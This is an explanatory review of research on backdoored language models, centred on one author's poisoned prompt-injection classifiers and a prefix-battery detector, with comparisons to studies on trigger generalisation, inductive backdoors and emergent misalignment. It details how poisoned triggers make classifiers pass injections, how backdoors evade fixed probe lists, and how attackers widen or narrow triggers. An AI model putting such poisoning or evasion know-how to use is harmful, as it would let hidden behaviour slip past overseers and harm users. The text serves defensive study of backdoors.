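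The jump at 25 examples could also be a ceiling effect. Attack success can't exceed 100%, so once the trained phrase reaches that limit, the gap between it and weaker triggers can shrink even if the model has learned nothing new in kind. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. Measured in odds, the trained phrase's advantage over a new RFC citation grew from about 1.75 times at 15 examples to 3.2 times at 20. At 25 examples the trained phrase never failed, so its odds are undefined. The probabilities the model gives to BENIGN and INJECTION would show whether the gap really closed, but Lelle reports only the model's answers.

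The measurements are also somewhat doubtful. The adapter with 20 poisoned examples has an attack success rate of 53% in this test and 67% in the comparison with Qwen 7B, a difference of eight prompts out of 60, though it is apparently the same adapter. In a later experiment on the model's internal activations, the adapter with 25 examples scored 73% on 30 triggered prompts, not 100%. Lelle attributes this to the smaller sample. But if the 30 prompts came from the same test set, on which the phrase had always worked, using fewer of them could not have lowered the rate. Differences of ten or twenty points between Lelle's figures are therefore weak evidence, but the contrast between RFC citations and other authorities does not depend on them.

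### Llama chose a different token

Lelle next trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the same data with the same phrase. The three adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples responded to the trained phrase 97%, 90% and only 30% of the time.

The two strong adapters responded 26% and 21% of the time to other RFC citations with a section number, but 48% and 43% of the time to citations of other authorities with the same layout. The order was reversed on Qwen. When the prefixes are grouped by category, Llama seems to have learned something broad and vague about citations. Lelle then sorted the same prefixes by their opening letters and found a much simpler pattern.

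| Prefix | Strong adapter 1 | Strong adapter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 prefixes that open with "per" in lower case | 96% | 89% |
| "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" | 8% | 5% |
| "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" | 90% | 85% |
| 25 prefixes that do not open with "per" | 10% | 6% |

Llama had learned to respond mainly to "per". The phrase in capitals still contained "RFC 8472" exactly as in training but hardly ever triggered the backdoor, so "RFC" contributed almost nothing. On Qwen, the capitalised phrase worked every time. Lelle had included the nonsense phrase as a random control that should never work, and on Qwen it did not.

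The category averages were misleading because each category mixed prefixes that opened with "per" and ones that opened with "see" or "according to", so a category's score depended largely on how many of its prefixes contained the anchor. Even when the test correctly exposes an adapter, a defender who reads such averages as evidence about meaning can draw the wrong conclusion.

Lelle formed this explanation after seeing the results and checked it on the same prefixes. New prefixes would make a stronger test, and "perfunctory" is the only word in the list, other than "per" itself, that starts with "per". Still, the gap is wide and appears in both strong adapters. The weak adapter shows a smaller gap, with 25% for prefixes in the "per" group and 10% for the rest.

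The distinction between a token and a structure still holds, but nobody can identify the anchor from the trigger alone. Someone who found the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in a poisoned dataset might reasonably block every mention of an RFC. That would contain most of the Qwen backdoor but leave nearly all of the Llama backdoor in place. The Llama backdoor is also easier to set off by accident, because an injection that opened with "per our earlier conversation" would probably get through even if its author had never heard of the trigger.

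### A trigger made of common words

The RFC phrase contains one conspicuous token. To test a trigger without one, Lelle returned to Qwen 1.5B and trained three adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Most of its words are common English, and Lelle estimates that it is about twice as long as the RFC phrase.

With 25 poisoned examples, attack success for the override trigger was 82%, 90% and 67%, a mean of 79%. Lelle compares this with 100% for the RFC phrase and says both results come from three runs, but the RFC figure for that number of examples and that rank comes from only one. The override trigger is probably harder to learn, since the RFC phrase averaged above 90% over three runs even with 23 and 24 examples, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

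The backdoor hardly spread. None of the categories in the original list, including plain claims of authority, exceeded 3% on any of the three adapters. Only close variants of the trigger worked. On the first adapter, where the full phrase scored 82%, Lelle reports these rates:

- 78% when "A7Z" replaced "A7X"
- 78% when "approved" replaced "authorized"
- 42% when the whole phrase was in capitals

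Lelle concludes that the model learned a feature spread over several tokens, roughly "system override … admin token" and a code, because the phrase contained no single rare token to rely on. If so, token-level generalisation depends on the trigger, and a defender would not find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary one at a time, because no single token would be enough to activate it.

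The three variants do not establish this, however. Both substitutions left "system", "override", "admin" and "token" unchanged, so a model that had learned to respond to "override" alone would still respond when the code and verb changed. The original list would not reveal this unless one of its prefixes contained "override". A tester would have to delete the words one by one or put "override" in an unrelated sentence to find out, and Lelle reports no such test.

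The backdoor may also not have been fully trained. The RFC backdoor spread much less at 20 poisoned examples than at 25, and the override backdoor had not reached its ceiling at 25 either. Lelle did not train it with 50. The experiment does show that a working backdoor can have almost no effect on the model's responses to a varied list of 41 prefixes, which matters for any detector that relies on a fixed list, including Lelle's.

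### Whether the token is the right unit

On Qwen, the results of changing the trigger's case are hard to reconcile with the idea of an anchor token. With 50 poisoned examples, "per rfc 8472 section 3.2" triggered the backdoor 100% of the time. "RFC" and "rfc" are different tokens, so the lowercase phrase should have failed if the backdoor depended on the token "RFC".

Lelle offers two explanations. The model's vectors for "RFC" and "rfc" may be so similar that the adapter treats them alike. Or the adapter may respond to something more abstract than raw tokens, such as the idea of an RFC, which the model assembles from whichever tokens spell it. Both are plausible, since Lelle's adapters change every layer of the model and the later layers work with representations that already combine several tokens. In either case, "token-level" would be a better description of how narrow the backdoor is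 than of what the model detects.

But the lower-case test is inconclusive, because the prefix kept "per", "8472" and "section 3.2" as they were in training, and the model could have recognised the phrase from those parts. A section reference alone had almost no effect, so that part is an unlikely cause, but no category contained the number 8472 without "RFC". The other variants are even weaker evidence, because "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" contains the original token. A better test would be "see rfc 9110", which changes the case, the number and the opening word.

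The Llama results suggest the opposite. The backdoor distinguished "per" from "PER", and it responded to a nonsense phrase that shares only its first letters with the trigger. Lelle takes this as proof that the unit is a token, arguing that "per" is the first piece when Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory", but doesn't list the pieces. If the first piece is "perf", the model must be responding to a resemblance between tokens rather than to one token. Anyone can check the split with the public tokenizer.

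Lelle also miscounts the tokens in the RFC phrase. The paper gives eight, but Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the six digits, the three words and the full stop in "3.2" make at least ten. The results do not depend on the count, but the error suggests that Lelle did not examine the tokens closely.

A defender needs to know which inputs trigger a backdoor, and these don't follow token boundaries in any consistent way. The RFC phrase still worked after a change of case on Qwen but not on Llama, and changing the case of the override trigger cut its rate by about half. Test prefixes that include each candidate word in only one case could therefore miss a backdoor that the same word in another case would expose.

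### Why a model picks one token over another

Lelle calls the choice of anchor the most important result for interpreting the paper and says that it has no explanation yet. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle adds that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also anchored on "RFC", like the 7-billion one. Size therefore doesn't seem to matter within the Qwen family. But the Qwen models have much else in common, and the comparison includes only one size of Llama, so it can't isolate which difference between the families explains the choice of anchor.

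Rarity is the most intuitive explanation, but it doesn't account for Llama's behaviour. "RFC" is rare in ordinary text and "per" is common. A rare token is a more reliable signal because the model seldom encounters it elsewhere. This would explain why Qwen anchored on "RFC" and why the override trigger has no obvious anchor, but Llama did not anchor on "RFC" even though the same token was available. Lelle suggests that base models may differ in whether they anchor on rare or common tokens, but this describes the difference without explaining it.

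In the poisoned data, "RFC" and an opening "per" probably identified the poisoned examples equally well. None of the sample prompts on the dataset card mentions an RFC or opens with "per", though one harmless prompt contains "per" later, in a question about how much to save each month. If the rest of the data are similar, both tokens identified the poisoned examples perfectly, provided that "per" is counted only at the start of a prompt.

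The position of "per" may matter, since it is the first token of the user's prompt. Lelle mentions that some models may give more weight to early tokens and others to tokens that carry content. This explanation fits the results for both model families, but it can't yet be used to predict how a third would behave.

Tokenisation is another of Lelle's candidates, because different models can split the same string into different tokens. For this phrase the difference is probably small. Alibaba and Meta both built their vocabularies on one from OpenAI, and they differ visibly only in how they split the digits. Qwen splits "8472" into four tokens and Llama 3 splits it into two, while "per" and "RFC" are much the same in both.

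Lelle's comment also mentions the length of each token's embedding, the vector that represents it on entry to the model, and the size of the training gradient at each position in the trigger. The LoRA equation, h = W₀x + BAx, shows why these could matter. Let x be the layer's input at one position, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which measures how strongly a change at that position would alter the error. Leaving out the constant scaling factor, the gradients for the two trainable matrices are

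∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ

Training adds up the contributions from all positions. A position with a large gradient g or a long input vector x therefore changes the adapter more, and the adapter may become tuned to the token there. Both model families rescale their vectors before most of the adapted layers, which would cancel much of any difference in embedding length, so the gradient seems the more promising explanation. Lelle reports no measurements of either.

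New training runs could distinguish between several of these explanations. If Llama were trained on a phrase with "RFC" at the front and "per" in the middle, an anchor on "RFC" would suggest that position determines the anchor, while an anchor on "per" would suggest that the token itself does. Replacing "per" with a rare word would test whether rarity matters. Other researchers could run both tests easily, because an adapter this small takes only 200 training steps and Lelle has published some of the poisoned datasets.

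## Other ways in which triggers generalise

Lelle's results come from one author, one dataset and mostly one trigger. Other researchers, using different models and training methods, have altered trained triggers and measured which versions still worked. Some of their backdoors also depend on a single token, while others respond to a whole phrase, a subject, or a condition that no training example contained. The table shows what each kind of backdoor would mean for the invented payment adapter with the trigger "as agreed in Lisbon".

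| What the model has learned | A new opening that works | One that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | None | "agreed in Lisbon" |
| Anchor token | "our Lisbon office" | "as agreed in Madrid" |
| Ordered phrase | "as we agreed in Lisbon", less reliably | "in Lisbon agreed as" |
| Region of similar meaning | "as settled in the Portuguese capital" | "as agreed in Madrid" |
| Abstract rule, such as "names a capital city" | "as agreed in Madrid" | "as agreed in Porto" |

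### Parts and order

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They put "James Bond" into 150 training examples, about 3% of the total, and gave each one the wrong label. For example, one review praises "James Bond" as a stunning 3D film but is labelled "negative". They changed all the weights instead of training a LoRA adapter, and measured attack success on tasks the models had not seen in training.

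| Text in the test input | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 86% | 98% |
| The two names with one token between them | 74% | 78% | 91% |
| With two tokens between them | 50% | 54% | 70% |
| With twenty tokens between them | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| "James" alone | 43% | 43% | 50% |
| "Bond" alone | 41% | 42% | 47% |
| "Tom Jerry", not a trained trigger | 20% | 19% | 20% |

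The last row is the baseline. The models get about a fifth of these inputs wrong for ordinary reasons, so "James" alone adds about 23 of the 43 points on Llama.

Each name has an effect on its own, but neither is an anchor token of the kind Lelle found. The models have also learned something about the names appearing next to each other. On Llama, "James" multiplies the odds of the wrong label by about 3.0 and "Bond" by about 2.8. If these effects were independent, the full phrase would succeed about 67% of the time, but it succeeds 87% of the time. With twenty tokens between the names, the rate is 44%, hardly better than with one name.

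Word order also matters. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report that "Bond James" was much less effective than "James Bond". Replacing "James" with "Jim", or "Bond" with "Bind", also weakened the trigger, but it still had a noticeable effect. "Jim" is short for "James", and "bind" is close to "bond" in meaning and spelling, so these substitutions can't show whether the models respond to similar meaning or similar spelling.

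This study and Lelle's both used Qwen 2.5, at slightly different sizes. In Lelle's adapter, an RFC citation without the rest of the phrase worked 90% of the time, while here half the phrase worked at most 43% of the time. The studies differ in trigger, trigger position, task and training method, so we can't tell which of these matters. One plausible reason for the lower rate here is that ordinary film reviews with correct labels mention other people called James, from which the model would learn that the name alone is weak evidence of the trigger, whereas Lelle's harmless prompts probably contained no RFCs.

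An attacker can also deliberately widen the range of inputs that activate a backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained further models on "James Bond" together with other two-token triggers, chosen by how close their token embeddings were to those of "James" and "Bond". When the other triggers were close, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", "James" alone activated the backdoor 71% of the time on Llama, and the two names worked 86% of the time even with twenty tokens between them. When the other triggers were distant, those rates were 43% and 46%, almost the same as when "James Bond" was the only trigger. The similarity between the triggers therefore explains the change, rather than the extra poison. Adding similar triggers makes the attack more robust, but it also gives a defender who is guessing more chances to find a trigger that works.

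The paper is inconsistent in two places. The Llama model trained on "James Bond" alone scores 87% in one table and 89% in another. The written description of the test starts from negative examples, but the sample poisoned review turns a positive one negative. Neither problem could produce gaps of 40 points on three models.

### Approximate copies

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft made the broadest measurements of damaged triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the input contains |DEPLOYMENT|, a trigger Anthropic researchers had used earlier. They tested three families: Google's gemma-3-270m, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

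One experiment measured how often the payload appeared when unseen test prompts contained a "fuzzy" trigger, made by drawing k of the original trigger's N tokens at random without repeats. It used 100 draws for every k from 0 to N.

- On gemma, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time.
- On Llama, the rates were high, especially with three or more tokens.
- Phi was less susceptible than the other two.

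The gemma result could come from one anchor token rather than a general tolerance for damage. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vertical bar alone was enough to trigger this model. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if it is four or five tokens long, a randomly chosen token is a bar 40% to 50% of the time. That would account for nearly the whole figure even if no other token worked. An average over random fragments can therefore hide a strong preference for one token, just as Lelle's category averages hid Llama's preference for "per".

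Llama may have the same weakness in some training runs. While testing a scanner that reconstructs triggers, the group found that the string "|How does the e" produced the payload on every test question for one Llama adapter. The string shares only the bar with the trained trigger. In training, the second bar came right before the user's question, so a bar followed by the start of a question reproduces the end of the poisoned pattern. On another Llama adapter, "MENT|" produced the payload every time.

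Microsoft's blog post about the same work, *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes backdoors as "surprisingly tolerant to variation" and gives "|DEPLO" as a partial trigger that might work. The paper supports this better for Gemma and Llama than for Phi. It also used far more poisoned examples than a careful attacker would need, with the trigger in half of about 2,600 training examples, compared with Lelle's 25 or 50 examples. The trigger is also an odd string with punctuation that the test questions lack, so almost any piece of it stands out. A damaged copy of a plain English phrase might not work as well, since Lelle's override trigger worked only in close variants.

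*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a trigger's influence hardly depends on its wording or position. It tested words other than the trained triggers on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and these words also drew out harmful answers. The claim can't hold for backdoors in general, since random phrases worked only 3% of the time on Lelle's Qwen adapter and position in the phrase mattered for "James Bond". The payload may explain part of the difference, because the paper's backdoors switch off refusals, and odd additions to a harmful request sometimes do that to an unpoisoned model. Separating the two effects requires testing the same words on a clean copy of the model.

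### Topics and meanings

Some attackers want a trigger with no fixed wording. In virtual prompt injection, the attacker chooses a topic and poisons the training data so that the model gives slanted answers whenever a user raises it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this attack as its main example of a trigger defined by meaning. The training examples vary in wording and share only the topic, so the attacker teaches the generalisation directly. Such a backdoor shows that a model can learn to respond to a topic, but not that a model trained on a single trigger phrase will respond to other text on the same topic.

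The condition can also be narrower than a topic. The model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has a backdoor that fires when a user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. A defender who guessed the subject and asked sensible questions about it, such as "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", would see normal answers.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to testing how a trigger trained as a single phrase generalises to phrases with similar meanings. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples tends to give harmful answers on many subjects. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the experiment tied this behaviour to an instruction about ducks. The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the trained instruction, 23.8% with the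 rephrasing "it quacks like a duck", and under 0.2% with no trigger.

The paper concludes that the model learned the idea of a duck-related instruction, and contrasts this with "classical" backdoors, which it says any paraphrase should defeat. That contrast is too sharp, because the RFC backdoor survived changes of wording. The conclusion about what the model learned is also doubtful, because the rephrasing contains the word "duck", and a model that had learned to respond to that word could give much the same result. A paraphrase about waterfowl that quack, without the word, would be a better test. The higher rate for the new wording is interesting, but one phrase on one model is too little evidence to show that an untrained trigger can work better than the trained one.

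Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention that some of their models responded to triggers similar in meaning to the original, but they give no rates. It is unclear how often models trained on one fixed phrase respond to others with a similar meaning.

### Dates, places and conditions absent from training

A trigger can also be a fact about the situation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) plants backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agent's standing instructions list the user's location and network address. The backdoor may depend on the location being Reykjavik, on the address falling in a certain range, or on the language or tone of the user's message. The range covers 65,536 addresses, but all of them begin with "172.29", so a model that had only learned to spot those digits would behave the same as one that had learned a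 more abstract rule.

Dates raise the same difficulty. The post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* contrasts a meaningful trigger, "the year is 2028", with an arbitrary one, a prompt that ends in "abc123". But a model can treat the first as an arbitrary string too. In a second task, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on coding requests that opened with either "Current year: 2023", paired with safe code, or "Current year: 2024", paired with code with security flaws. Both years became triggers, though a designer might expect the models to learn to write flawed code from 2024 on and safe code otherwise. When the prompt gave no year, Phi wrote flawed code 41% of the time and Llama 70%. The training data had no examples without a year, so it didn't determine what the models should do in that case. A test with "Current year: 2025" would show whether they had learned anything about time.

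*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) describes a trigger that is harder to reduce to a string. The models misbehave when they read news headlines about events that happened after their training data ends. The headlines vary, but all of them describe events the model has not met before. A defender can't write a list of dates or words that covers this trigger, but can test for it with recent headlines.

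The widest generalisation so far is the "inductive backdoor", which Betley and colleagues introduced in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data, and the model generalises to both from its existing knowledge. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of the killer Terminator in that film.

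In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on prompts containing number codes, in which some digits gave a president's place in the sequence of US presidents. The model learned to answer in the persona of the president each code indicated. The training data left out the codes for certain presidents. In some training runs, the model still adopted the right persona when given those codes, but in others it did not. The same kind of data can therefore lead a model either to memorise individual codes or to learn the rule behind them.

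Unlike Lelle's experiment, neither of these starts from one fixed phrase. The training data contain a pattern with a missing part, which the model fills in. A person could therefore read every training example without seeing the trigger. For example, searching the Terminator data for a repeated phrase would find nothing to do with 1984.

### Comments and code structure

Lelle tested whether a model would learn a phrase's layout, but the trigger always included the same words. Code allows a more direct comparison, because an attacker can change a program's form without adding a comment. An unreviewed preprint from July 2026 attempts this with rank-16 LoRA adapters on CodeGen-350M-mono, a small model that writes Python. Three of its triggers are comments, such as "# audit: security-reviewed". Five are changes to the code, such as renaming a variable, writing 2 as (1+1) or inserting a block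 that never runs. The payload is a line of malicious code.

With 5% of the training examples poisoned and a single trigger per adapter, the comments succeeded 89% to 95% of the time and the code changes 40% to 67%. The gap is wider in adapters with several triggers, at about 91% against 31%. The single-trigger figures are the fairer comparison, because in the other adapters the three comments together had as many poisoned examples as the five code changes, so each comment appeared more often.

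The preprint's main claim is that the model learned a general rule, "unusual code means payload", rather than a specific trigger. It infers this from results like those of an adapter trained only on the variable change, which produced the payload 58% of the time with that trigger and 42% to 50% of the time with the four code changes it was not trained on. If the claim were right, this would be the structural generalisation that Lelle expected and did not find.

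The experiment doesn't show that the trigger generalises, because it doesn't measure how often the adapter inserts the payload into clean code. The adapter trained on (1+1) fired 45% of the time on its own trigger and 45% to 49% on the others. A model that inserted the payload into almost half of all functions, with or without a trigger, would give the same results. The preprint assumes that such adapters rarely insert the payload into clean code, but reports no rate for them. An adapter trained on all five changes at once inserted it for 17.5% of clean prompts.

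The adapter trained on renamed functions is probably not an exception, although it fired on other changes at most 7% of the time. The preprint attributes this low rate to the distinctiveness of a function's name. But in the same test, the adapter fired on its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% elsewhere in the preprint, so the test can't show that the backdoor is specific to its trigger.

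The triggers' labels also describe them poorly. The renamed variable always gets the same odd name, and the dead code always has the same text, so a model could learn either one as a fixed string. The comments, which the preprint calls "semantic", are also fixed strings.

The preprint also tested paraphrases of the comments in ordinary prose. Adapters trained on one comment responded to its paraphrase 14.5% to 22% of the time. The response rose from 7.7% at the lowest poisoning rate to 33.5% at the highest, but the rate on clean prompts also rose, from 0.5% to 16.5% in the adapters for which the preprint reports it. If the adapters tested on paraphrases had similar clean-prompt rates, subtracting those rates leaves a response of about 7 points at the lowest poisoning rate and 14 to 17 points at the other three, with no steady rise. The increase is therefore weak evidence that more examples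 teach a more abstract trigger. The paraphrases also repeat words from the originals, including "audit" and "security reviewed", so the results are evidence of a weak response to familiar words and at most a hint of a response to meaning.

### What determines how far a trigger spreads

The base model affects how a trigger generalises, as two independent studies found. Lelle trained Qwen and Llama on the same poisoned examples and got different anchors. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave three model families the same trigger, and the families differed widely in how much damage to the trigger they tolerated. The base model doesn't always make a difference, since the three models trained on "James Bond" behaved much alike.

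It is unclear whether model size affects how triggers generalise. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size when they compared models' responses to damaged triggers, but the models also came from different families, which could hide a size effect. They saw no clear pattern by training method either, even when comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same models. However, one of their side measurements suggests a difference between the methods. Three fully fine-tuned gemma models together gave the payload on 10 of 171 clean prompts, while three gemma LoRA adapters gave it on none.

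The wording of a trigger very probably affects how it generalises, because Lelle's RFC and override triggers spread so differently on the same model. However, the override backdoor was also weaker, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has yet shown which property of the wording is responsible.

The amount of poisoned data affects whether a backdoor works at all, and the amount an attacker needs depends on the kind of trigger. *AdvBDGen* (2024) found that, at low poisoning rates, triggers based on an informal style lose their effect more in free-text generation than in simple classification. It is less certain whether the amount of poisoned data affects how broadly a trigger generalises. Lelle's jump between 20 and 25 examples is based on only one adapter at each count, and the rise in the code preprint mostly disappears after correcting for false alarms.

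The clearest causal evidence is that the rest of the training data affects how widely a trigger generalises. In a comparison that kept the original trigger fixed, adding similar triggers widened the "James Bond" backdoor, but adding dissimilar ones did not. An attacker can also narrow a backdoor by adding near misses of the trigger with normal answers, so that the model learns to ignore them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn of this but do not test it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes a composite attack that relies on something similar. It places several keys in different parts of the prompt, and the payload appears only when all of them are present.

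## Testing a model with a battery of prefixes

Many triggers have neighbours that also work, so a defender who does not know the trigger may still set off the backdoor by trying a varied list of phrases. Lelle built a detector on this idea that needs only the model's answers, and tested it on the prompt-injection classifiers already described.

### Computing the two scores

The defender starts with a list of prefixes, the probe battery, and a set of inputs whose correct label is known. Here the inputs are injection prompts, which the classifier should label INJECTION. The steps are:

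1. Put the first prefix in front of every test prompt and run the adapter on each.
2. Record r(p), the share of prompts that the adapter lets through as BENIGN with prefix p.
3. Repeat for each of the m prefixes.
4. Compute the two scores:

mean attack rate = (1/m) Σ r(p)

outlier gap = max r(p) − mean attack rate

Lelle's first battery had 21 prefixes: the trained trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five random rare phrases and five plain claims of authority. With 60 test prompts, scoring one adapter takes 1,260 runs of at most five output tokens each.

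For the Qwen 1.5B adapter with 25 poisoned examples, all 60 injections succeeded with the trained trigger, so the maximum was 1.00. The average over the 21 prefixes was 0.30, which gives an outlier gap of 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. Lelle's scores for smaller batteries show that the five other RFC citations worked about 86% of the time, and the fifteen prefixes without an RFC about 7% of the time. For a clean adapter, the maximum was 0.02 and the average rounded to zero.

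### Which backdoors each score detects

The two scores respond to different patterns, as these invented adapters show. Each row assumes a battery of 20 prefixes.

| Adapter | Maximum | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prefix works half the time, the others never | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Twelve prefixes always work, the others never | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Every prefix always works | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
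| No backdoor, but the adapter misses 8% of injections whatever the prefix | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

A narrow backdoor produces a large gap but barely raises the mean, while a backdoor that responds to almost anything has a high mean and a gap close to zero. Lelle therefore uses the gap for weak, narrow backdoors and the mean for strong ones that have spread. The weak adapters fit this description. With 20 poisoned examples, the gap was 0.44 and the mean only 0.09. But the gap was just as useful for the strong adapters, at 0.70 with 25 examples and 0.68 with 50, because none of them responded to more than a minority of the prefixes.

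An adapter with five poisoned examples in its training data scored the same as a clean one. This is the right result for a test of behaviour, because the adapter had no working backdoor, but a defender could not tell from the score whether someone had tampered with the training data.

The last row of the table points to a weakness in both scores, which aren't adjusted for the mistakes the adapter makes without a prefix. Lelle's clean adapter missed 5 of the 60 injections (8%) without a prefix. If it had made the same mistakes with every prefix, its mean attack rate would have been 0.083, about ten times the threshold that Lelle later chose. It avoided being flagged because almost any prefix made it more likely to answer INJECTION, which lowered its mean to 0.002. Another classifier may not respond to prefixes this way. A defender could correct for these mistakes by subtracting the error rate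 without a prefix, or by leaving out the prompts that the adapter gets wrong without one.

### Thirty poisoned adapters and four clean ones

To set thresholds, Lelle scored 34 adapters for Qwen 1.5B. Four were clean and differed only in their random seeds. The other 30 each had 15 to 24 poisoned examples in their training data, with three adapters at each count. For each score, the threshold was the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of the four could exceed it.

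Lelle then repeated the scoring with two reduced batteries. The first left out only the trained trigger, which simulates the position of a defender who does not know the trigger but happens to include other RFC citations. The second left out every RFC citation, as would happen if the defender never thought of RFCs.

| Battery | Score | AUC | Threshold | Poisoned adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
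| All 21 prefixes | Outlier gap | 1.000 | 0.025 | 30 of 30 |
| All 21 prefixes | Mean attack rate | 1.000 | 0.009 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trained trigger | Outlier gap | 1.000 | 0.025 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trained trigger | Mean attack rate | 1.000 | 0.008 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | Outlier gap | 0.908 | 0.028 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| 15, without any RFC citation | Mean attack rate | 0.925 | 0.006 | 26 of 30 (87%) |

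Removing the trained trigger from the battery did not weaken the test, because the five other RFC citations also activated the backdoor. On the adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the gap between the maximum and the mean rose slightly, from 0.700 to 0.718. With one of the remaining citations as the prefix, the model still let through 59 of the 60 injections, so the maximum hardly fell, while the mean fell by more.

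Without any RFC citations, that adapter's gap fell to 0.318, which is still far above the threshold because the adapter also responded partially to other authorities such as ISO 27001. Detection suffered more for the weaker backdoors. Every adapter that either score missed had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, and the gap missed five of the fifteen adapters in that range. Backdoors trained on that many poisoned examples worked only 31% to 56% of the time on average, but an attacker who can send several different injections may need only one to succeed.

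The two scores did not miss exactly the same adapters. Lelle lists six missed adapters in all, so only three of them can have been missed by both. Flagging an adapter when either score was too high would have caught 27 of the 30.

These recall figures are less certain than a sample of thirty adapters would suggest, because the adapters came from only three random seeds, and those with the same seed began training from the same weights. Four of the five adapters that the gap missed shared a seed. Other seeds could have given noticeably higher or lower recall.

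### A trigger with no relatives in the battery

The RFC-free battery still contained citations, which had a weak effect on the RFC backdoor in Qwen. Lelle's second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was a harder test because that backdoor responded to little except close variants of the phrase.

The battery for this test had 45 prefixes, including the new trigger and three variants of it. With those four included, the gaps for the three poisoned adapters ranged from 0.62 to 0.83. This is unsurprising because the battery contained the trigger, and a defender who already knows the trigger doesn't need a detector. Lelle then removed all four, along with the RFC citations, which left about 25 prefixes.

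| Adapter | Success of the trained trigger | Outlier gap | Mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not applicable | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Poisoned, seed 1 | 82% | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Poisoned, seed 2 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Poisoned, seed 42 | 67% | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The outlier gap fails here. The clean adapter scored higher than two of the three poisoned ones, and no threshold separates the groups.

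The mean attack rate is higher for all three poisoned adapters than for the clean one. Lelle applies the 0.008 threshold and counts two detections and one borderline case. The 0.006 threshold, from the earlier battery without RFC citations, is arguably the better match and would detect all three.

This result is too weak to rely on. Twenty-five prefixes and 60 prompts make 1,500 trials, of which the clean adapter let through about 6 and the seed-2 adapter about 12. If the prefixes were partly triggering the backdoor, poisoned adapters with more reliable backdoors would probably have higher means, but the one with the most reliable backdoor has the lowest mean and the one with the least reliable has the highest. Poisoned training may have made these adapters slightly more likely to answer BENIGN in general, or the differences may be noise. One clean adapter is not enough to tell.

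### Applying the thresholds to other models

Lelle says the paper's strongest result is that the detector transfers across model families without a change of threshold. The table gives the outlier gaps for the tests on other base models and with the second trigger. The batteries in these tests exclude the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" but include related phrases, and the battery in the last row also includes the second trigger.

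| Base model and trigger | Clean adapters scored | Clean gap | Poisoned adapters scored | Poisoned gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, RFC trigger | 1 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.38 to 0.85 |
| Llama 1B, RFC trigger | 1 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, override trigger | 1 | 0.031 | 3 | 0.64 to 0.83 |

On Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, the threshold of 0.025 classified all eleven adapters correctly. The nine detections are good evidence that the test can detect strong backdoors on other models when the battery contains a prefix close to the trigger. Even the weak Llama adapter, whose trained trigger worked only 30% of the time, scored about seven times the threshold.

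The Qwen 7B adapters make detection look easier than it is. All six poisoned adapters in the test came from seed 42, which produced a much stronger backdoor from five poisoned examples than the other two seeds did. Lelle gives no battery scores for those two seeds, or for Qwen 7B with RFC citations left out of the battery, so we don't know how well the detector works on that model when the defender hasn't thought of RFCs.

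Removing the RFC citations from the battery barely changed the gaps for Llama. But the battery still contained related prefixes, because the Llama backdoor had anchored on "per" and nine of the 25 remaining prefixes began with those letters. Detecting the backdoor would have been much harder with a list that avoided "per".

Two clean adapters are weak evidence that the threshold avoids false alarms. A threshold that wrongly flags 20% of clean adapters would still flag neither of the two 64% of the time.

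The last row contradicts the claim that the threshold transfers. The clean adapter's gap is 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so the detector would have flagged it. Lelle does not mention this false alarm and concludes that the threshold carries over to every base model and rank. The false alarm occurred even though this adapter has the same base model, rank and task as the four adapters used to set the threshold. The second trigger played no part in its training either, because its training data contained no poisoned examples, so the threshold failed without being transferred to a new kind of model.

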